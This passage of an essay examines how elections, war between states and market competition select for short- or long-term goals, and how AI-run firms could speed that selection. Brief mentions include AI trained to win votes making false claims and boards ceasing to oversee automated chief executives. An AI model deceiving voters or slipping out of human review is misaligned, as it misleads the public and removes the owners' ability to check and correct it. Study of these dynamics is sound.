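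Company managers in Stein's model neglect hidden investments for the same reason. But in Rogoff's model, elections also select for competence, which voters want, so removing the budget cycle could make voters worse off. A law that froze budgets before elections might hide which leaders are competent, or push leaders to prove it in more wasteful ways.

Rogoff noted that the cycle would disappear if someone could monitor the government and report the results credibly and at no cost to voters. Neither the incumbent nor the opposition can do this, because voters have no reason to trust them. Obedient AI that worked for the voters might be able to do it if the government let it inspect the accounts, just as investors' own AI might expose a manager's hidden cuts.

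Rogoff's model can also be used to defend voters with short memories. Achen (2012), in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, observes that in nearly all studies of how the economy affects elections, only the last year or two seem to matter to voters. Ignoring earlier years would be a serious mistake if a leader's ability never changed, but in Rogoff's model it changes from year to year, as advisers leave and new problems come up, so old results are a poor guide to how the leader will do next.

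### Whether deficits win votes

Brender and Drazen, in *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005), found that governments ran larger deficits in election years, but that the effect disappeared when they excluded new democracies. They counted a country as new for up to its first four elections after becoming democratic.

Published studies probably overstate the size of such cycles. Suppose elections raise deficits by 0.2% of GDP, and journals publish only results clearly above zero. A study with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points gets published only if it finds an effect of about 0.6% or more, so published studies with that error will report 0.73% on average. Those with a standard error of 0.1 points will report about 0.28%. Researchers who combine many studies can use this pattern to correct the average, by estimating what a perfectly precise study would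 have found. Mandon and Cazals did this in *Political Budget Cycles: Manipulation by Leaders versus Manipulation by Researchers?* (2019). They concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets to win re-election, but that the literature significantly exaggerates how much.

A budget cycle shows only that politicians respond to elections. Whether elections select for spenders depends on who wins. Brender and Drazen (2006), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, examined 347 campaigns in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003 and found that deficits didn't help incumbents in any group of countries. In developed countries and old democracies, a leader who improved the budget balance by 1% of GDP in the election year was 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to win. An equal improvement earlier in the term added 3 to 4.5 points. The version published in 2008 reached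 the same conclusions.

Voters also seem to have longer memories here than in Nordhaus's model. In poorer countries and new democracies, an extra percentage point of annual growth over the whole term raised the chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points, and growth in the election year counted no more than earlier growth. In developed countries, growth made no clear difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the studies Achen describes, many of which look at a single country, often the United States.

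These results don't prove that voters punish deficits. A leader who is likely to lose has more reason to spend, and several studies in Dubois's survey find larger election-year cycles under unpopular governments. A leader who is sure to lose may also run up debt to limit what the next government can do. Deficits would then correlate with defeat even if the extra spending won a few votes. Dubois mentions work by Aidt and colleagues in which higher election-year spending increased the incumbent's lead. Klomp and de Haan, in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, found that elections hardly affected budgets in most of 65 democracies, but where they did, the incumbent gained a few votes.

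A government can also favour some voters without increasing the deficit, by moving money to them from others. In *Pork Barrel Cycles* (Drazen and Eslava, 2006), even rational voters reward this, because a leader who builds their road before an election may really care about roads like theirs. So a budget that looks responsible in total may still neglect the future.

### Floods that didn't happen

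Spending on natural disasters gives a clearer comparison, because the government can pay before or after a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined American election results with data on disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

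Ordinary impatience can't easily explain this. Even if all $15 came after twenty years, the return would be 14.5% a year, which should satisfy most people. It's more likely that voters notice a relief cheque but not a flood that a levee prevented. Some of the benefit may also come under the next president, who would get any credit for it.

American disaster spending has shifted toward what wins votes. Between 1988 and 2012, spending on relief grew thirteenfold while spending on preparedness stayed flat, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*. More frequent or severe disasters could explain some of the growth in relief, but they would also have been a reason to spend more on preparedness.

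People do say they want preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators underestimate how much voters support it. Both findings can be true, since someone may sincerely favour levees in a survey and then vote without knowing whether anyone built them. If so, a politician might win votes by making preparedness visible.

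### When democracies invest

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and found that elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. He argued that to do this, a government must be fairly safe from losing the next election, confident that the benefits will arrive, and able to overcome or compensate the groups that would pay.

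Canada met these conditions in the late 1990s. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the state pension from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest the extra money. Workers started paying more right away, mostly to support pensions after 2020. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition and won again in 2000. By 2025, the fund held more than C$700 billion.

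A pension fund's goal is distant, but progress towards it is easy to measure. Actuaries can estimate today whether the money will last, and anyone can look up what the fund is worth. Jacobs's cases therefore show that voters and politicians can tolerate a long wait, but give much less evidence about goals like the twenty-year firm's, where nobody can check progress along the way.

Governments can also protect a policy by giving up control of it. Most studies in Dubois's survey find that an independent central bank reduces election cycles, though some evidence from Germany and the United States contradicts this. Cycles are also smaller where voters have access to free media, as one would expect if poor information causes the cycles.

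Elections seem to favour results that voters can see and credit to the government. These are often quick results, but they can also include a smaller deficit or a growing pension fund. Voters can also be misled about what they see. In El and Zou's simulated campaigns, training AI to win votes increased false claims in some cases.

Elections are not a powerful form of selection, even though they remove losers quickly. Suppose restrained leaders win 54% of their re-election campaigns and big spenders win 46%, a gap consistent with Brender and Drazen's figures. If half of the newcomers who replace defeated leaders are restrained, the share of restrained leaders settles at 54%, however many elections there are. A successful firm can keep growing, but a leader who wins re-election still runs only one country. The effect is also easy to reverse because the next government can change the policy,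 though it can't always undo the damage caused by its predecessors' failure to invest.

### How often states die

No electorate chooses between states, but states can conquer each other. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), compared them to firms in a market. No one tells a state how to behave, but states that neglect their security will suffer, and others will imitate the most successful. This can make armies and policies similar everywhere, whatever each government wanted.

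Waltz thought that states rarely disappear. He bet that the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda were more likely to exist in a hundred years than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, but the other five states still exist.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about 50 of them by force. Until 1945, a state died roughly every three years. If around 60 existed at a time, each had about a 0.6% chance of dying in a given year. By comparison, half of new firms close within five years, which is a yearly risk of about 13%.

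Location explains many of these deaths. Fazal found that states between two rivals were in particular danger, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A far-sighted state and a short-sighted one in the same place would both have been at risk. We therefore can't learn from many of these deaths which goals survive.

After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored it within seven months. Fazal credits an international norm against conquest, which the United States has supported. Nuclear weapons probably helped too. The norm did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

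Under these conditions, a state can give up a lot of military strength and survive. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has spent heavily on schools and health care since. It has survived, though it relies on its neighbours' restraint and on protection from others. Few states have copied it.

### Muskets and land

Clarke's New Zealand example comes from a period when no such norm protected anyone. In 1821, the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika returned from a trip to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets and attacked tribes that had very few. Historians often estimate that the Musket Wars killed around 20,000 people.

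Most tribes survived by getting muskets too. They prepared flax fibre, which Europeans wanted for rope, and traded it for guns, at one point giving about a tonne for each musket. Some moved to the unhealthy swamps where flax grew, and had less time to grow food. By the late 1830s most tribes had muskets, so the weapons gave little advantage and the fighting died down. The tribes had lost many lives and done a great deal of extra work, and they ended up with roughly equal weapons.

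The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a centuries-old law against killing. In 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes landed there with guns. The Moriori met to discuss resistance and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed hundreds and enslaved the rest. Of about 1,700 Moriori, only 101 were alive in 1862. Selection between groups can therefore be extremely strong when one group won't suspend a principle and no outsider enforces peace.

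The link from muskets to the loss of Māori land is weaker. The large sale that Clarke mentions took place in 1848, when the Musket Wars were largely over, and the British paid with money. By then, much of the problem was that the buyers broke their promises. Around 540 chiefs had signed the Treaty of Waitangi, expecting more British settlers but not the loss of their authority. From 1858, many tribes united behind a Māori king, partly to stop selling land. A collective agreement like this could have ended the race, but it came after settlers had grown numerous. The British invaded the king's territory in 1863 and confiscated land under a law passed that year.

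Conquest therefore explains much of why the tribes couldn't recover control. Competition among them mattered to that outcome mainly because it delayed their cooperation.

### Why war can reward saving

A state that is weak now is vulnerable to its military rivals, but strength depends on factories, skills and tax systems that take decades to build. Suppose two states start with the same output. The first spends 10% of it on its army and grows 2% a year. The second spends 4% on its army, invests the difference and grows 3.5% a year. If war comes immediately, the first has two and a half times as much to fight with. After twenty years, the second has about a third more output, so with enough warning it could outspend the first. Whether rivalry favours the patient state depends on how soon war comes and how much warning there is, much as the patient fund's survival depended on when its clients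 left.

Eighteenth-century Poland shows what can happen to a state that neither arms nor builds. Its nobles kept taxes low, and a single member of parliament could block any law. Prussia had fewer people but an army roughly ten times as large. Between 1772 and 1795, Prussia, Russia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves. Poland's nobles had left it weak mostly to keep their money and freedom in the present, not to pursue a distant goal.

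Britain fought France repeatedly in the same century with about a third of France's population. It managed this partly because lenders trusted Parliament to repay them, which let it borrow more cheaply than the French crown, which had often defaulted. Keeping such promises is costly in any one year and benefits a state only if it keeps them for decades. In this case, war favoured an honest institution that needed constant upkeep.

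But a state can plan far ahead without caring for its people. Joseph Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten, or they would crush it. His government forced resources out of farming and into heavy industry, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. After Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet factories built more tanks than German ones did. Economists still dispute whether such brutality was necessary even for industrial growth. The policy was long-term, had measurable results and built up capital, but it was terrible for the people who lived under it.

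### Blocs that save at different rates

In the 2021 discussion of Critch's production web, Christiano named war between blocs with higher and lower savings rates as one of the most obvious ways competition could do harm. He didn't think saving more gave a bloc a large advantage in the long run. But even a small difference in growth can give two blocs a reason to fight.

Suppose two states start with the same resources and earn 20% a year on them. One reinvests 40% of its income and grows 8% a year, while the other spends more on its people, reinvests 25% and grows 5%. After 25 years, the first is twice as large. The second can foresee this, so if it expects the first to attack or bully it later, its best time to fight is now. The first might promise never to use its advantage, but once it is much stronger, nobody can make it keep the promise. Both could prefer peace and still end up at war,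 even if each has obedient AI that forecasts everything correctly.

Faster growth would give the blocs less time to find a solution. If AI made both economies grow ten times as fast, the same gap would open in about two and a half years, less than many arms treaties take to negotiate. Christiano concluded that it was important to think about what agreements people, or AI acting for them, would try to reach to avoid such wars. One option is a treaty that limits military spending but lets each bloc save as much as it likes. Another is for the weaker bloc to keep weapons that make conquest too damaging for an attacker, however small the bloc is. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous.

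Competition between states favours those that can turn resources into force when they need it. High saving and long-term planning help with this, so rivalry doesn't generally favour short-sighted states. Rivalry works against states that spend on people's present welfare, or on distant goals that add nothing to their strength, unless someone else protects them. Until 1945, this selection was slow for most states and catastrophic for a few. Since then it has worked mainly through growth and imitation. If a state grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rivals, its economy shrinks by about 26% relative to theirs over thirty years, and it loses influence but rarely its independence.

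Some conquests have also been reversed. Poland reappeared in 1918 after 123 years, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991 after about fifty. These recoveries depended on the defeat or collapse of the conquerors, and on a population that still wanted its own state. If AI let one country disarm the others before they could respond, the low death rate of states since 1945 would be a poor guide, because it depended on nuclear deterrence and the threat of outside intervention, which made conquest unattractive.

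## Whether AI-run firms would speed up selection

American retail chains needed thirty years to take about a sixth of their industry's sales from single-shop firms, even though the chains' shops were far more productive. If firms run by AI could expand much faster, differences between firms that now take decades to affect an economy might reshape it before voters or courts could respond.

### Why firms evolve slowly

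In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why no superb company has cloned itself and taken over every industry. He answers that firms vary and fail but can't replicate. A bacterium divides into nearly identical copies, but a company's new division may lack whatever made the company good, because that depended on particular people and how they worked together. Branwen suspects that many firms can't even copy themselves from one decade to the next, as founders leave and habits decay.

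Decay like this can stop selection before well-run firms take over. Suppose well-run firms grow 9% a year and ordinary ones 5%, but each year 2% of the well-run firms' resources become ordinary, because a founder retires or a new branch never learns the old habits. The well-run firms then settle at about 45% of the economy. If they lost more than 3.7% of their resources this way each year, their share would shrink towards zero despite their faster growth.

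Firms also learn slowly from failure. Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. If it failed after billions of decisions, the owner couldn't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget or a war. Managers therefore rely on quicker measures, such as daily users, which can mislead them. Bankruptcy eventually corrects the mistake, though a large company like Sears may take decades to fail.

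Branwen treats bankruptcy as a test that nobody can cheat forever, but it tests only whether a firm can pay its bills.

### Firms made of software

Branwen ends by forecasting that as firms gradually turn into software, they may start to replicate precisely and become more efficient far faster than before. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed this idea with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They imagine firms whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Patel says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he gives no timetable.

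In his account, a firm with one excellent AI engineer can have a million, because each extra copy needs only computing power. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace every middle manager, then pass what they learn back to a central version. A firm that was good at building hardware companies could start a hundred of them, each with $100 million and in a different industry.

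Patel thinks the copies would all work for the firm's profit, which would remove the usual conflicts between staff and employer. But he expects a bigger problem between shareholders and the AI chief executive, because the AI would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Even if the AI is obedient, shareholders may judge its twenty-year plan by this year's results, much as the clients of Tony Dye's fund judged it by short-term results.

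### How long a takeover takes

Suppose one type of firm grows faster than all the others. Its *odds* are its share of resources divided by everyone else's, so a type with 1% has odds of 1/99 and a type with 99% has odds of 99. If *g* is the gap between the natural logs of the two yearly growth factors, the odds are multiplied by *e*^*g* each year. To go from 1% to 99%, they have to grow 9,801-fold, so

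years needed = ln 9,801 / *g*, or about 9.2 / *g*.

| Gap in log growth rates | Faster type's yearly gain on the rest | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 460 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 46 |
| 1 | 172% | 9 |

If profit firms grow 9% a year and twenty-year firms grow 5%, the gap between their log growth rates is 0.037. Profit firms then take about 250 years to go from a 1% share to a 99% share, and half that time to reach an even split.

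Whether faster growth across the economy widens the gap between firms' growth rates depends on how a firm's purpose affects its growth. Suppose the purpose lowers the firm's log growth rate by 10%, however high that rate is. If its rivals grow at a log rate of 0.03 a year, roughly like today's world economy, they need about 3,100 years to go from a 1% share to a 99% share. At a log rate of 1, which means growing 2.7-fold every year, they need 92 years.

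But in both cases, the rivals have to grow about 10⁴⁰-fold before the takeover is complete, which is far more than the Earth could support. Over a more plausible 10,000-fold expansion, the size of the firm with the purpose relative to its rivals falls to about 40% of what it was at the start. That takes around 300 years in the slow economy and nine in the fast one. The loss is the same in both, but in the fast economy people have much less time to notice it and change the rules.

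Some costs take up a smaller fraction of a firm's return as growth speeds up. The giver in the four-principal example spent 3% of its wealth on its customers each year. That was 30% of its return when capital earned 10%, but it would be only 3% if capital earned 100%. A firm that spends a fixed fraction of its wealth therefore loses share no faster in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one.

Delays, by contrast, set a firm back more when the economy grows faster, because people don't think any faster. Suppose a firm stops expanding for one month each year while its human board reviews its plans, but otherwise grows at the same rate as its rival. At a log growth rate of 0.05 a year, it ends a decade about 4% smaller than the rival. At a rate of 1, it ends up 57% smaller. Critch's boards, which stopped meeting their automated chief executives because the meetings slowed the company down,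 would feel much more pressure at the higher rate. A firm in a fast-growing economy might therefore be able to stay competitive while being generous, but not while deliberating carefully.

### What AI would change

In company data, profitable firms grow only slightly faster than others, partly because they have to find and train people before they can expand. If a firm could use its cash to add skilled AI workers the same day, its growth would depend much more on its profits. This would speed up selection, but selection would still favour reinvestment.

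More faithful copying would let selection go further as well as faster. If well-run firms lost 0.1% of their resources to decay each year instead of 2%, they would settle at about 97% of the economy instead of 45%. In the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token, slightly altered copies of a single founder's instructions made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when the researchers removed agents at random.

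But a firm can also copy its purpose faithfully, which helps far-sighted owners more than others. If AI cut the postponer's yearly risk of abandoning its aim from 2% to 0.1%, its chance of keeping that aim for fifty years would rise from 36% to 95%.

Trying more variants has a less consistent effect. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone, populations that also learn and pass on what they learned, and AI agents that also generate several versions of themselves and keep the best. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, because it can only multiply what already exists. Inherited learning removes this problem. When learning works well enough, the AI agents adapt fastest.

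The returns to search diminish quickly, however. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly as twice the log of the number of variants, so a thousand variants give only three times the gain that ten do. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

Searching through variants also requires a score to compare them by. Lo and Zhao show that if agents choose variants by the wrong target, more variants only bring them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can correct this eventually, but perhaps slowly. A profit firm can test a thousand sales plans against this month's accounts. The twenty-year firm can do the same when it wants to make money, so its growth needn't suffer. But it has no such score for its actual purpose, and if it uses customer satisfaction instead, testing a thousand variants may take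 it further from what it wanted.

Quicker feedback makes this difference larger. A population that needs a hundred generations to adapt would take 500 years if each generation lasts five years, but about two years if each lasts a week. The twenty-year firm would still wait twenty years for its first real result.

More variants and quicker feedback change which purposes firms serve well, because both favour purposes that someone can check soon. But unless serving a purpose brings in money, they don't change which firms grow.

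### If every firm can buy the same AI

All this assumes that firms continue to differ. If every company can rent the same system, better-run firms lose much of their advantage, and there is less variation for selection to act on.

Lo and Zhao's model shows how quickly this effect could grow. In it, the growth that a population loses by behaving wrongly equals the relative entropy between its behaviour and the best behaviour, which is the same penalty that traders face for inaccurate beliefs. Close to the best behaviour, halving the error reduces the lost growth to about a quarter.

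Suppose one of two products sells each year and the other fails, and the first product succeeds 60% of the time. A firm grows fastest if it puts 60% of its capital into the first product every year and the rest into the second. A firm that splits its capital evenly loses about 0.02 a year in log growth, so firms with the best split would need about 460 years to go from 1% to 99% of the capital when competing with firms like it. Against firms that put 55% into the first product, they would need about 1,800 years. A shared AI that halved everyone's errors would therefore make selection on methods about four times slower.

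Firms won't converge completely. Patel points out that General Motors could hire or copy the equivalent of Tesla's engineers but would still lack Tesla's driving data. He expects such data and other intellectual property to matter more once skilled labour is cheap to copy.

Firms also copy methods more easily than purposes. The twenty-year firm can adopt the profit firm's warehouse software without adopting its aim. Suppose three quarters of a growth gap of 0.04 comes from better methods and the rest from money spent on customers. Copying the methods would lengthen the takeover from 230 years to about 920. The remaining gap comes from purpose, and copying can't close it unless the owner responds to the incentive by changing what the firm is for.

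However, a firm that copies a method can also copy the purpose behind it. In the token market, the instructions that saved money also led to wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues say such links may be hard to anticipate. A firm that buys a rival's complete AI management system, with its targets and ways of ranking customers, might copy more than it meant to.

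Convergence can also hurt long-run performance. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models a choice between using AI as a complement and using it as a substitute. Substitution is more efficient at first, but complementary use overtakes it after 18 generations of learning because it preserves more variety. However, when individuals compete within one population, complementary use can't resist invasion by substitution, so it can lose before its long-run advantage appears. Shorter generations wouldn't necessarily help, because they would speed up both the invasion and the later gains.

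### Chips, power and permission

A firm can copy software in minutes, but building a power station takes years. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power project that opened in 2023 did so about five years after its developer requested a grid connection. Factories need land and planning permission, and banks and drug companies need licences. When such limits hold back every firm equally, they also narrow the gap between the fastest firms and the rest.

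But scarcity can make a small disadvantage decisive. Suppose an hour on a scarce chip earns any firm $100, and the twenty-year firm has to spend $5 of that on its customers. The profit firm can bid up to $100 for the hour, while the twenty-year firm can bid only $95. If chips were plentiful, the $5 would slow the twenty-year firm a little, but when there aren't enough for everyone, it may get none. Owning chips protects the firm from being outbid, though it gives up the extra money it could have earned by renting them out.

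People also decide who gets these resources. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that, at first, people will choose which systems receive computing power even when AI systems design their successors. The traits that spread will then depend on what those people reward. A far-sighted firm could keep its resources for decades or lose them within a month, depending on how patient its investors are.

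### When few firms are left

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms grow until doing one more thing inside the company costs more than buying it from outside. Patel uses this argument to predict that AI firms will become much larger than today's firms, because copies of the same AI can work together cheaply. He doesn't think one firm will inevitably take over the economy. A company that grows too large may plan according to internal measures that no longer match what customers will pay for, and without competitors it might not find out.

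Concentration can also end the competition that produced it. An owner with 90% of a market and no serious rival can spend money on distant goals without falling behind. For the postponer in the four-principal example, this would be a good time to stop waiting. But the accumulator grew just as fast, so selection doesn't make either more likely to reach this position. What happens next depends on what the winner wants, and if its AI is obedient, little else inside the firm matters.

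The starting positions may then matter for a long time. *From Firms to Computation* warns that technical standards, data advantages, concentrated expertise and legal precedents could make early decisions about how to use AI hard to reverse.

### Signs so far

The fully automated firm is still a forecast, but parts of it exist. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, which Lo and Zhao summarise, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. They took about 88 hours to reach the solution and another 17 to check it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is an example of copying and merging on a large scale, but software could check the answer, and the result is little evidence of how well such agents would manage a company.

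Ordinary firms had gone much less far in 2025. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people in business, 23% said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. About two fifths reported that AI had any effect on company-wide profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. Use has probably grown since, and people may misjudge how much AI contributes. But if a firm reinvested all its profit and grew 10% a year, a 5% rise in profit would increase its growth to only 10.5%. Firms growing at that rate would need about 2,000 years to go from 1% of resources to 99% if their competitors kept growing at 10%.

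Much larger gaps have appeared among companies that sell AI. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025, a log growth rate of about 2.5. So a gap above 1 is possible for a year, but people ran the company, it started small, and revenue isn't the same as control over resources.

Corporate concentration was rising long before AI agents existed. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. In 2025, seven technology companies made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure partly reflects what investors expect from AI, so it can't confirm those expectations.

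No sizeable company seems to be run mainly by AI yet. Even Anthropic's AI shopkeeper depended on people to restock its shelves. The law also requires all directors to be human in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, and at least one in Britain. These rules make a person legally responsible, but that person could approve whatever the AI proposes.
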